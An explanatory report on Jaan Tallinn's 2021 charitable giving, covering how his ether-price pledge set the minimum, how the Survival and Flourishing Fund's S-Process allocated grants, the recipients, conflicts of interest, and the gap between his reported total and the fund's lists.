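# Jaan Tallinn's 2021 philanthropy report and the growth of his giving with cryptocurrency prices

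## The 2020 pledge and how it tied giving to the price of ether

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who was one of the founding engineers of the internet-calling service Skype. He has long funded work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future potential. Each spring from 2021 to 2025, he published a short account of his giving the year before. He reported giving $4.3 million in 2020. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, published in April 2022, reports $22 million for 2021, about five times as much.

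The price of ether (ETH) explains much of the increase in Tallinn's giving. Ether is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central owner. In 2020 Tallinn pledged that his giving would keep up with ether's price, which then rose several times over. This raised the minimum he had to give, but he gave more than the minimum in both years, so the price does not explain the whole increase.

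### Tallinn's reasons and his cryptocurrency

Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa before he helped to build Skype, and he later invested his Skype money in European technology start-ups. Kahn (2020), in the Fortune article *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traced his concern about superhuman AI to an early investment in DeepMind, the London company that Google's parent now owns. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the moderator Nathan Labenz recalled meeting him around 2010, when Tallinn had recently finished with Skype and gave a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. Time magazine cited both when it put him on its 2026 list of influential philanthropists, according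 to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*.

He explained his reasons in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). He ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, a method he took from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. By these criteria, he puts AI first and synthetic biology second. He reserves third place for "unknown unknowns", because the first two are less than a century old as ideas and the next century may well bring another.

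His argument about AI starts from the idea that humans are only just clever enough to build a machine more intelligent than themselves. An AI that does not share its makers' aims is plausibly easier to build than one that does, so a species barely able to build such a machine will more likely build the dangerous kind. Stopping is also hard, because people join races when others do and then cannot get out.

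Tallinn also supports life extension, though he ranks it below the survival of civilisation. By 2021 he was increasingly keen on charities that write software no company has a commercial reason to write. He said that a donor can see what the money produced and be fairly sure that the software would not otherwise exist, which is much harder to judge with research.

In the same interview, Tallinn discussed blockchains as a coordination tool that lets a whole civilisation agree on a piece of data without trusting anyone to look after it. He told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. Kahn had found two gifts in the accounts of Faculty AI, a London company in which Tallinn already owned shares. One was 350 ether in January 2018, worth about $434,000 at the time, and the other was 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $316,000. Both went towards work on making AI systems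 safer and easier to understand. Tallinn gave the coins themselves because selling them first would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give.

Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022) reported a far larger sum. Citing documents and an unnamed source, it said Tallinn had lent $110 million worth of ether to Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried helped to set up before the exchange FTX. Tallinn called in the loans, and said he did so mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing. The Faculty gift implies a price of about $1,240 per ether in January 2018. At that price the loan came to nearly 90,000 ether, though this is only a rough estimate because the price swung widely that winter. Semafor's *Alameda Research lost money in its early days* recounted that Alameda lost $2.5 million converting the loan into cash,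 because ether fell while the firm was still selling. These reports don't establish how much ether Tallinn held when he made his pledge in 2020, but they show that the 20,000 ether he chose as the yearly amount was well within the range of sums he had handled.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Most of the 2020 money went out through the grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, established with Tallinn's support. Before SFF existed, Tallinn gave to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity Critch had co-founded, which passed some of Tallinn's donations on as grants to other organisations. BERI decided to leave this grantmaking to others, and in 2019 it gave SFF about $2 million in starting funds from a grants programme he had funded.

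SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It mainly organises the decisions about who gets donors' money, whereas an ordinary fund collects the money and has its staff decide. SFF invites applications and has independent assessors examine them using a procedure called the S-Process. Donors then make the grants. Some of the money passes through a donor-advised fund in SFF's name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity that a donor pays into, later recommending where the money should go.) The assessors use Tallinn's published priorities as a guide, but they may support applications outside them and sometimes do.

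This is convenient for someone with most of his wealth in a volatile currency, because he need not set money aside in advance and can hold on to his assets until there is a particular organisation to pay.

### The pledge

Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a page of philanthropic policies together with "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024". He was publishing it, he wrote, "for common knowledge", so that other people could know what to expect of him. The commitment fixed a minimum for each of the five years:

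*pledged minimum = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether in that year*

If ether's lowest price in a year were $500, for example, he would have to make $10 million of grants. The price of ether only determined the dollar amount, which he could give in dollars, bitcoins or anything else he owned.

Only endpoint grants count towards the minimum. An endpoint grant goes to an organisation that uses the money itself rather than re-granting it. Tallinn noted that his total for 2021 included $1.9 million for re-granting organisations, and that some of this probably did not belong there. He wrote "some" rather than "all", perhaps because part of the money had already reached its final recipients within the year. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* lists administrative overhead and the development of philanthropic software separately from endpoint grants.

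Under Tallinn's definition, money moved into a donor-advised fund would not count toward the pledge until someone spent it on a grant. This restriction closes a familiar loophole, in which a donor can move millions into such a fund in December, call it that year's giving, and leave it there for a decade before any working charity receives money.

The more unusual choice is to value the pledge at the year's lowest price. Leaving aside taxes and fees, this means that a donor who pays by selling ether within the year never has to sell more than 20,000. Suppose ether starts a year at $100, climbs to $400 in the summer and falls back to $100 by December. At the year's lowest price, a pledge of 20,000 ether comes to $2 million, which the donor could raise by selling 5,000 ether in the summer or 20,000 in December. At the year's peak price, the same pledge would come to $8 million, and a donor who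 waited until December would have to sell 80,000 ether.

He also knows on 1 January that the most he can owe for the year is 20,000 times that day's price, because the year's lowest price cannot be higher. If the price later falls below that price, he will owe less. A later rise does not increase the amount, so a donor who makes his grants in the spring cannot fall behind on the pledge because of a boom later in the year.

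These terms favour the donor. One bad day can cut the minimum donation for a whole year, even if the price recovers within a week, while a boom raises it only if ether stays above its old level on every day of a calendar year. Over five years, a lasting rise does increase the minimum after a delay, but a spike that comes and goes between two lows never does, however much the donor could have made by selling during it.

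A fixed-dollar pledge would have put more of the price risk on Tallinn and less on the charities. Raising $4 million takes 40,000 ether at a price of $100 and fewer than 6,000 at $700. The 350 ether that Faculty received in January 2018 was worth $434,000 at the time, but would have fetched less than $40,000 at the bottom of the market in March 2020. A donor whose wealth varies this much must either promise a sum small enough to survive a crash, which looks stingy in a boom, or promise a large one and risk failing to pay. Charities have good reason to prefer a fixed sum, because they pay salaries in dollars and hire for years at a time. Under Tallinn's formula, a fall in ether reduced what they could count on when other donors with cryptocurrency were likely to be poorer too. He could give more than the minimum in bad years, but he had not promised to.

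Tallinn could also have pledged a percentage of his wealth, which would have tracked his means more closely than the price of a single asset, but outsiders could not have checked it. Shares in private start-ups have no daily price, and Kahn, writing in 2020, had only another business publication's estimate of $900 million for the year before. By contrast, anyone can easily calculate the pledged minimum from a chart of ether prices. However, that minimum did not closely follow his actual fortune. If he had sold all his ether and the price had then risen tenfold, he would still have owed ten times as much. If ether had slumped while his company shares soared, the minimum would have dropped as he grew richer.

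The formula looks like a sensible compromise for Tallinn, who held mostly cryptocurrency and wanted to make a promise that outsiders could verify. The pledge is weaker than "20,000 ether a year" sounds, because it values the ether at the year's lowest price, which can be a small fraction of the price at which he could have sold.

### The first year

The year 2020 illustrates that weakness. Tallinn said his $4.3 million of endpoint grants was about twice his minimum commitment, which implies a minimum of roughly $2.15 million and a lowest ether price of about $107. Market prices are consistent with this. Ether reached its low for the year in mid-March, during the crash at the start of the pandemic, at around $110 by daily closing prices and in the $90s by the lowest trades. The minimum was therefore between about $1.8 million and $2.2 million, and he gave roughly 2 to 2.4 times that amount.

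By the end of December, ether cost several times its March low. The price must have been close to $718 or higher, since Tallinn gives $718.11 as the lowest price of 2021. At $718, 20,000 ether were worth $14.4 million, and the $4.3 million he had given was worth only about 6,000 ether. The rise did not change what he owed for 2020, which was still based on the March low. But because the price stayed above $718 throughout 2021, his pledged minimum for that year was $14.4 million, nearly seven times the 2020 minimum.

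## The two Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds of 2021

Tallinn had pledged to give at least $14.4 million in 2021, so he needed far more places to send money than he had the year before. SFF ran two grant rounds that year with him as the main donor, and recommended 44 grants from him worth $18.4 million in total. He later reported $22 million for the whole year. SFF's announcements list individual grants without totals, so the grant count and the $18.4 million come from adding up those lists.

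In each round, six people called Recommenders assessed the applications. The S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", turned their judgments into suggested amounts for the donors, whom SFF calls Funders, to give. It favors projects that at least one Recommender very much wants to fund, whereas most grant committees favor projects that their members can agree on.

### How the S-Process works

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the second round from the inside in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* (2021). Tallinn approached people he thought would be good Recommenders, then picked six, partly at random and partly by rules of thumb such as mixing newcomers with people who had served before.

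Each Recommender began by giving every applicant a marginal value function, which states how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant has already received. The software asked for three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the bend of the curve between those points. If the curve is a straight line, the function is

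*v(x) = a × (1 − x/c)*

where *x* is the money received so far, *a* is the value of the first dollar and *c* is the amount at which extra money stops being useful. With *a* = 10 and *c* = $200,000, the first dollar is worth 10, a dollar given after the first $100,000 is worth 5, and a dollar given after $200,000 is worth nothing. One dummy applicant, "hold", stood for keeping the money for a later round.

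The software then simulated the grants by giving each Recommender a notional budget and having them take turns. On each turn, it moved $1,000 from one Recommender's budget to the applicant whose next dollar that Recommender valued most. Each grant moved the applicant further along every Recommender's curve, so two Recommenders with the same favourite would share its cost and each have money left for a second choice.

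The Recommenders saw the results, met to discuss them and revised their numbers. The second round had three main meetings and an optional one, and the software highlighted the disagreements most worth discussing. The inputs locked at the end of the last meeting.

Funders also entered value functions, but theirs were for Recommenders. Each Funder stated how much good would come from a given Recommender directing the next dollar, and this determined the budgets. In the second round, the Recommender with the most influence directed about twice as much money as the one with the least. Funders could then adjust the final amounts. They could also make grants that the S-Process had not recommended.

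An invented example shows how one enthusiast can secure a grant. Suppose that Ada and Ben are the only Recommenders and that each directs $100,000. Three applicants can each use exactly $100,000, and to keep the arithmetic simple, every dollar up to that limit is equally valuable. Ada and Ben rate the value of a dollar like this:

| Applicant (invented) | Ada | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 0 | 5 |
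| School | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Journal | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

A committee that used the average would fund the school and the journal. Under the S-Process, Ada's whole budget goes to the laboratory and Ben's goes to the school. The journal gets nothing, although both of them like it. If the Funders trusted Ben more and gave him $150,000 and Ada $50,000, the laboratory would get $50,000, the school $100,000 and the journal $50,000.

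The software never compares Ada's numbers with Ben's, so Ada gains nothing by writing 1,000 instead of 10. But Ben's zero doesn't count against the laboratory. If he thought the laboratory was dangerous, he could stop the grant only by changing Ada's mind or appealing to the Funders.

SFF chose this design deliberately, and there is a good case for it when the aim is to find unusual projects. Averaging favours applicants nobody objects to, but a strange and valuable idea may have only one supporter who understands it well. The S-Process lets that person get the idea funded, though it also means that one person's mistake can get a bad project funded.

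### What the two rounds recommended

The first round took place in the first half of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names four of the six Recommenders: Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka and Adam Marblestone. It lists 27 grants from Tallinn, totalling $9,513,000, and seven from Jed McCaleb, totalling $243,000. Like Tallinn, McCaleb had a cryptocurrency fortune; he had helped create the Ripple and Stellar networks.

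These were recommendations that the Funders intended to follow, but SFF warned that a few might fall through for practical reasons. The list could also omit some grants, because any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. A veto kept the grant off the list but did not stop a Funder from making it. SFF promised to publish all of its own grants on its homepage, but made no such promise for grants that came directly from Tallinn or McCaleb. The $9.5 million is therefore the total the group endorsed, and Tallinn may have given more as a result of the round.

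For the second round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) set a deadline of 23 August and estimated that $8 million to $12 million would be granted at the end of November. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists 17 grants from Tallinn, totalling $8,859,000. McCaleb gave $250,000 to a project supporting the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. A new Funder, the Casey and Family Foundation, gave $500,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong. This brought the round to $9.6 million, within the estimated range. Habryka served again, alongside Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes and three anonymous people.

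By then, the six Recommenders had unanimously given up the veto so that the list could be complete. Mowshowitz explained that he would have felt obliged to use it against one organisation, and that not using it against others would have looked like approval. By its second round of 2023, SFF had a milder substitute, an asterisk beside any grant that a Recommender wished to disown publicly (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

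Tallinn's grants also became larger. The average rose from about $352,000 in the first round to $521,000 in the second.

### Where Tallinn's money went

Twelve recipients account for $13.4 million of Tallinn's $18.4 million, or 73 percent. The table leaves out what other Funders gave them.

| Recipient | Tallinn's grants, both rounds | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2,092,000 | Made grants, many of them to individuals, for work on humanity's long-term future |
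| Alpenglow | $1,898,000 | Advised the British government and others on extreme risks |
| LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,435,000 | Ran a forum on reasoning and AI, and offices for people working on AI safety |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | Studied how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, especially from AI |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $1,207,000 | Taught techniques for clearer thinking |
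| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | $1,154,000 | Planned food supplies for a nuclear winter and similar disasters |
| David Krueger's group, Cambridge | $1,000,000 | Researched AI safety |
| Andrew Critch at CHAI | $898,000 | Researched AI safety |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $699,000 | Made grants to build up the effective altruism movement |
| New Science | $647,000 | Tried out new ways of organising and funding basic science |
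| Centre for the Governance of AI | $591,000 | Researched AI policy |
| Ought | $542,000 | Built AI tools to help people reason and do research |

Alpenglow is better known by its later name, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British charity that works on AI, biosecurity and climate change. The EA Forum's page on the charity had recorded the change of name by June 2021, but SFF's lists continued to call it Alpenglow Group Limited.

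Tallinn's money could make a big difference to the largest recipient, the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund wrote in its *May 2021* (2021) report that it had spent $1.4 million in 2020, hoped to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021, and had asked SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million. SFF gave it $675,000 in the first round and $1,417,000 in the second, which together exceeded its total spending in 2020.

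Under a strict definition, which counts only recipients that worked mainly on AI safety research, AI governance, or training and supporting people in those fields, fourteen grants went to AI safety. They came to $6.0 million, a third of Tallinn's total. Including the Center on Long-Term Risk among them is a judgment call, because it focuses on extreme suffering, and AI is only the most likely cause.

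The strict rule leaves out four large recipients that did some AI work among other things: the Long-Term Future Fund, Alpenglow, LessWrong and Lightcone, and the Center for Applied Rationality. Together they received $6.6 million. Counting all of it would raise the AI share from a third, which is probably too low, to 69 percent, which is certainly too high.

The rest of the money went to a variety of causes. ALLFED received the most, but Tallinn also gave $347,000 to Expii, which makes mathematics lessons, and $137,000 to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules. Another $103,000 went to the European Biostasis Foundation, which researches how to preserve bodies at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, a goal related to his interest in life extension. Synthetic biology was second on his list of dangers, but no name or stated purpose on either SFF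 list mentions pandemics or biological weapons. However, Alpenglow did work on biosecurity, and SFF could only recommend projects that applied.

### Conflicts of interest

Several people who ran or shaped the process had ties to the organisations it funded. Habryka led the LessWrong team and helped choose the Long-Term Future Fund's grants as one of its managers. The team and the fund together received $3.5 million from Tallinn over the year, 19 percent of his total. Habryka was a Recommender in both rounds and, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), in the previous one. He had also helped build the S-Process, as he told Austin Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Grace led AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. It received $221,000 from Tallinn and $82,000 from McCaleb in the round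 she served in.

Neither announcement lists Critch, SFF's founder, as a Recommender, but he co-developed the S-Process and received $898,000 for his research, paid to the university's foundation. He had also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, and his charity BERI received $1.3 million from Tallinn on behalf of five projects. Tallinn gave $145,000 to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he had co-founded, and $37,000 for its collaboration with BERI.

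SFF had rules for conflicts of interest. As Mowshowitz described them, Recommenders declared their conflicts after looking through the applications, and the group voted on each one at the first meeting and on any that came up later. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise discuss it or direct money to it. Mowshowitz had to stand aside from Lightcone because he wrote on LessWrong and had friends there. He believed this cost Lightcone a fair amount of money, since he would gladly have funded it.

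The S-Process needs this safeguard more than an ordinary committee does, because a single supporter is enough to secure a grant. But standing aside doesn't remove all influence. Suppose Ada runs the school and cannot fund it. If she pays for the journal, which Ben also likes, Ben has more money left for her school. There is no sign that anyone did this in 2021, and Mowshowitz thought his colleagues had been cooperative rather than strategic.

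Outsiders can't check how well the rules worked. The announcements don't list who declared a conflict or stood aside, and anonymous Recommenders held five of the twelve places over the two rounds. The rules also covered only Recommenders, so they did not apply to Critch's role as a designer of the system.

These ties did not wrong Tallinn, who knew the people involved and could spend his money as he liked. In a field this small, the people best able to judge an applicant have often worked with it. The ties matter more to rejected applicants and to other donors, who might assume that the groups on SFF's list were chosen by people with no connection to them.

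### Mowshowitz's praise and criticism

Mowshowitz was an outspoken critic of the effective altruism movement, but he thought Tallinn had chosen a very strong group. He wrote that everyone took the job seriously, helped the others reason and wasted very little time. He also liked the value functions, because they forced people to be concrete.

His main complaint was that six people with other jobs had too little time to assess a long list of organisations. They often relied on existing impressions, and some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation. He suggested hiring staff to research every applicant before the Recommenders began. Another Recommender raised the same problem in *SFF is very suboptimal*, which calls the idea behind the S-Process attractive but its implementation bad. SFF had asked that Recommender to look over some 150 to 200 applications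 in one hour, or about 20 seconds each.

Closer scrutiny of ALLFED's application, for example, raised doubts about its estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war, which averaged a range of figures. A critic pointed out that every year without a nuclear war is evidence for the lower figures, so the average should fall over time. ALLFED did not change its estimate, and some Recommenders began to doubt its honesty. Mowshowitz made his own calculation, found that the work was still well worth funding, and applied only a moderate penalty. ALLFED at first replied that its source had already allowed for the peaceful years. Its head, David Denkenberger, lowered the estimate after several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz. They spoke after the round had ended, so the conversation could not affect the $979,000 grant.

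Mowshowitz also thought that the value functions rewarded applicants for asking for too much. On a straight-line curve, if an applicant says it can use only $100,000, the next dollar after $80,000 is worth 20 percent of the first, and by then the software will probably be giving money to other applicants. If the applicant claims it could use $400,000, that same dollar is worth 80 percent of the first. An applicant that inflates its request is therefore much more likely to get all the money it really needs than one that makes a small, honest request.

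He objected that Recommenders had no way to register harm. The second round gave $485,000 to the AI Objectives Institute, whose political aims he considered damaging, and he would have vetoed the endorsement if he still could. He proposed letting Recommenders enter negative numbers that everyone could see. SFF's partner company took a different approach years later. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company can refuse to handle a grant it considers too risky, and it now asks outside organisations, including CHAI, for their opinions on disputed cases.

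He also worried that most of the money went to organisations within the effective altruism movement, although SFF has no formal connection with it. On the second list, half of the $9.6 million went through charities with "Effective Altruism" in their names, and adding Lightcone, which he also counted, brings the share to 59 percent. Insiders knew how to apply and what to write, and some of the Recommenders already knew and trusted them. Mowshowitz tried to broaden the pool of applicants by inviting Emergent Ventures India, a programme that backs talented individuals, and it received $115,000.

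The criticism most relevant to the growth of Tallinn's giving is that the round had too much money. According to Mowshowitz, any one of the six Recommenders, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it only because each was willing to fund some applicants that the others were not. An applicant therefore only had to look better than leaving the money unspent, even if it was not among the best, and Mowshowitz thought that most of the decisions depended on that test.

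He blamed the surplus mainly on cryptocurrency, which had made several of the movement's donors rich faster than good projects could appear. Tallinn's pledge added to the pressure to spend, because it required grants in 2021, while recommenders could put money into "hold" for a later round. If they had held back the whole second round, Tallinn would have had to make at least another $4.9 million of grants elsewhere by the end of December.

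## The April 2022 report: the total, the grants outside the rounds and the pledge

Tallinn published his 2021 results in a short post on 28 April 2022. He had made $22 million of endpoint grants, against a pledged minimum of $14.4 million, based on ether's low of $718.11. The $1.9 million that went to four re-granting organisations (the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, Impetus Grants and "PPF") may not all count as endpoint grants. He left out a large charitable project that was still under way, and said he might report it in a later year.

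The $22 million was about 1.5 times the minimum he had pledged, and still 1.4 times the minimum if all of the $1.9 million is excluded.

SFF's lists provide a rough check that does not depend on his own total. In its two 2021 rounds, SFF recommended $18.4 million in grants from him. Excluding the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund leaves $15.6 million, still $1.2 million above the minimum. This supports his claim but does not prove it, because the check assumes that nearly all of those grants went through by the end of December, and SFF had planned to settle the second round at the end of November.

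His margin was thinner than the year before, because the minimum had grown faster than his giving.

### When ether was cheapest

Ether was at its cheapest in the first days of January. *Ethereum Price History* (Nibley, 2022) gives the same low as Tallinn, $718.11, but no date. Convex's *Ethereum in 2021* uses a single price for each day, and its lowest is $730.37, on 1 January. The $718.11 is probably the cheapest trade within a day, which a daily series would miss. It must have come at about the same time, because the price soon rose well above that level. According to The Block's *ETH breaks above $900 to highs not seen since February 2018* (2021), ether had jumped 21 percent in 24 hours to $905 by the morning of 3 January. From February onwards, it never closed below $1,369.

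Ether's price peaked in November. Convex puts the peak at $4,812 on 8 November, while CME Group (2021), which runs a large futures exchange, reported $4,847.88 on 10 November, based on its own reference rate. The table shows the value of 20,000 ether at several points in the year.

| Point in 2021 | Price of ether | Value of 20,000 ether |
|---|---|---|
| Year's low, as Tallinn reported it | $718.11 | $14.4 million |
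| 1 January, daily price | $730.37 | $14.6 million |
| 1 February, lowest daily price after January | $1,369.04 | $27.4 million |
| 10 November, peak | $4,847.88 | $97.0 million |
| 31 December, daily price | $3,682.63 | $73.7 million |

Ether ended 2021 at five times its starting price, but the rise did not increase the minimum Tallinn had pledged to give for that year. If January had been excluded, the minimum would have been $27.4 million, and his $22 million total would have fallen more than $5 million short.

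The later gains may still have affected his giving, since they made him richer and he gave $7.6 million more than he had to. But he gave far less than 20,000 ether was worth at the prices of the time. At the average of the twelve month-end prices, about $2,830, his $22 million was worth roughly 7,800 ether.

### The gap between the total and SFF's lists

Tallinn's total of $22 million is about $3.6 million more than the $18.4 million on SFF's lists. This difference may not equal the amount he gave outside the rounds, because the lists record what he intended to give when SFF announced each round, while his total records what he counted as given during the year.

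Tallinn may have given more than $3.6 million outside the rounds. A few recommended grants may have fallen through, as SFF warned, and others may have gone out in early 2022. If $2 million of the recommended grants did not count towards 2021 for either reason, he would have given $5.6 million outside the rounds.

Other differences have the opposite effect. The $3.6 million could include grants that came from SFF rounds, such as one that SFF recommended in 2020 and Tallinn paid in 2021, or one that a Recommender's veto had kept off the list for the first round of 2021. Rounding also matters, because "$22M" could mean anything from $21.5 million to $22.5 million.

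Some of Tallinn's grants were paid late, at least in later years. In his overview for 2024, he mentioned grants from that year that were "slow to disburse".

### Why the $1.9 million looks too small

SFF lists a total of $2.8 million in grants from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, about $900,000 more than he said he had given to all four re-granting organisations.

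The Long-Term Future Fund's own reports do not support the obvious explanation, that some of the money arrived after the end of the year. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) records that the fund had received the $675,000 from the first round. According to *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022), it received the $1,417,000 from the second round "at the end of 2021". On these dates, the fund alone received more than $1.9 million from Tallinn within the year.

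Timing could still explain this if "received" was loose wording for a grant that SFF had announced in 2021 and Tallinn paid in early 2022. The amounts would then fit, because the $675,000 and the EA Infrastructure Fund's $699,000 come to about $1.4 million, which leaves roughly $500,000 for Impetus Grants and PPF. If the $1,417,000 is counted instead, the total is too small to include the EA Infrastructure Fund's full grant, let alone the other two.

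There are two reasons to doubt this. Both funds' second-round grants were to go through branches of the same charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, so it would be a little odd for one to arrive in December and the other weeks later. And in his 2024 overview, Tallinn left the slow grants out of his count for early 2025, which suggests that he assigned them to the year of the decision. If he did the same in 2021, late payment would not have changed his figures. He may have added up the re-granting money carelessly, as he had pointed out that he was far enough above the minimum for it not to matter.

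### What the Long-Term Future Fund did with the money

Under Tallinn's definition of an endpoint grant, it also matters how much of this money the fund had passed on by the end of the year. The fund made grants of $982,469 in the period covered by its July report and $2.1 million in the second half of the year, so the $675,000 had probably reached its final recipients before 2022. The fund probably still held most of the $1,417,000 at the end of the year, because that money came when the year's grantmaking was nearly over.

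Some of the fund's grants went to people close to those Tallinn was already funding directly. The July report includes $150,000 for Nick Hay to do AI safety research at CHAI, with Andrew Critch as one of his advisers, and $85,530 for a doctoral student of David Krueger. But the fund also paid for projects unlike anything on SFF's lists. For example, it gave $200,000 towards a tournament in which experts and skilled amateur forecasters would estimate the chances of human extinction and other disasters.

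Adding up the money available for such work can count these dollars twice, because they appear on SFF's lists as grants to the fund and again in the fund's reports as grants to people like Hay. Tallinn's total includes only what he gave, so it doesn't count them twice, but adding it to the fund's total would overstate the field's income by up to $2.1 million.

It is also possible that his second grant did not increase the fund's budget. At about the same time, the fund received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. The two grants add up to exactly $4 million, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy agreed to bring the total up to a round number once it knew what SFF had recommended. If so, an extra $100,000 from Tallinn would have saved Open Philanthropy $100,000 and left the fund no better off. The reports do not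 include an explanation of how Open Philanthropy chose its amount.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

In his post, Tallinn named only two recipients outside the rounds, Impetus Grants and PPF. SFF's two lists for 2021 include neither of them.

PPF is the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, opened on 27 October 2021. The date and the abbreviation are in the launch post by Hoeijmakers (2021), in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists Tallinn among the donors who supplied its first $1 million. It names four others and says there were more, without giving anyone's share, so his gift was somewhere below $1 million. (SFF's lists do include a body with the same initials, the Players Philanthropy Fund, but only as the charity that received ALLFED's money on its behalf.)

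The fund invests donations in shares and keeps them for a time when they can do unusual good, which may be decades or even centuries away. The idea came from Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist. According to Inside Philanthropy (2021), he argued that donors can do more good by investing for the future than by spending everything now. He expected the fund to be most useful after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other donors' giving.

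Tallinn's gift to the fund is therefore the clearest example of money that should not count towards the pledge, just as money held in a donor-advised fund does not. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists three grants in the years since, of $2,000, $2,600 and $5,393, while the fund has $3.2 million invested. The fund makes these small grants to keep in practice. By Tallinn's own definition, then, nearly all of his gift had still not become an endpoint grant years later.

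His gift makes more sense as a hedge. A donor who shared Mowshowitz's worry that there was more money than good projects might well save a little for when funding was scarcer.

### Impetus Grants

Impetus Grants began in the autumn of 2021 to fund research on the biology of ageing, which fits Tallinn's interest in life extension. According to the programme's own description in Fight Aging!'s *Impetus Grants for Longevity Research* (2021), scientists could ask for $10,000 to $500,000 and would have an answer within three weeks. Universities could keep at most 10 percent for overheads. The programme aimed to fund ideas that ordinary funders would find too risky, and it arranged a special issue of the journal GeroScience so that researchers could publish failures as well as successes.

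At least three reviewers read each application, and the programme tended to fund a project if even one of them strongly supported it. This is close to the principle behind the S-Process, and the programme had a similar weakness over conflicts of interest. Martin Borch Jensen, who conceived the programme, explained in a comment that the reviewers were anonymous partly so that they could apply for grants themselves. Another reader asked how anonymous reviewers without a shared plan would avoid funding the same low-impact work as earlier ageing programmes.

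In that comment, in late September 2021, Borch Jensen named only one donor, Juan Benet, the founder of the cryptocurrency project Filecoin, and said that other names would follow. Jed McCaleb, the other donor in both of SFF's 2021 rounds, also contributed. Tallinn confirms in his post that he gave something in 2021 but doesn't say how much. The programme eventually grew to $26 million and had made 98 grants by the time the Federation of American Scientists published *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*. With decisions this fast, some of Tallinn's money could easily have reached laboratories before the end of the year, which would make it much closer to an endpoint grant than his gift to the Patient Philanthropy Fund was.

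If late payment is the right explanation, the two gifts together came to about $500,000. The $22 million would then no longer include the Long-Term Future Fund's $1,417,000, which would widen the gap between his total and SFF's lists to about $5 million. The two gifts would account for only a tenth of that gap.

### The project that Tallinn left out

Tallinn called the unreported project substantial but did not give its name, purpose or amount. If it cost him money in 2021, his charitable spending that year was higher than $22 million. He thought he would probably report the project in 2023 or 2024 if ether kept its price, because the S-Process could not handle so much money alone.

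That reason only makes sense if he meant the project to help him meet a later year's minimum, since he had already met the 2021 minimum. At the price on 31 December 2021, 20,000 ether were worth $73.7 million, four times the total SFF had recommended he give in both rounds. If ether had stayed near that price throughout 2022, he would have had to find somewhere outside SFF's rounds to give more than $50 million.

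Counting earlier spending towards a later minimum would have loosened the pledge, which set a separate amount for each year. A charity hoping for a grant in 2022 gains nothing from money Tallinn spent in 2021. He could have reported the project at once and added it to a total that was already well above the minimum. By leaving it out, he could count it in a later year, when the pledge might be harder to meet.

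## What became of the pledge and the giving from 2022 to 2026

Ether fell from about $3,700 at the start of 2022 to a low of $993.64 that year, so Tallinn's pledged minimum for 2022 was $19.9 million instead of the $73.7 million implied by the price at the end of 2021. He gave $23 million, and he also exceeded the minimum in 2023 and 2024, the last two years of the pledge.

| Year | Reported giving | Ether's lowest price | Pledged minimum | Giving ÷ minimum |
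|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $22 million | $718.11 | $14.4 million | 1.53 |
| 2022 | $23 million | $993.64 | $19.9 million | 1.16 |
| 2023 | $44 million | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | 1.85 |
| 2024 | $51 million | $2,100.00 | $42.0 million | 1.21 |

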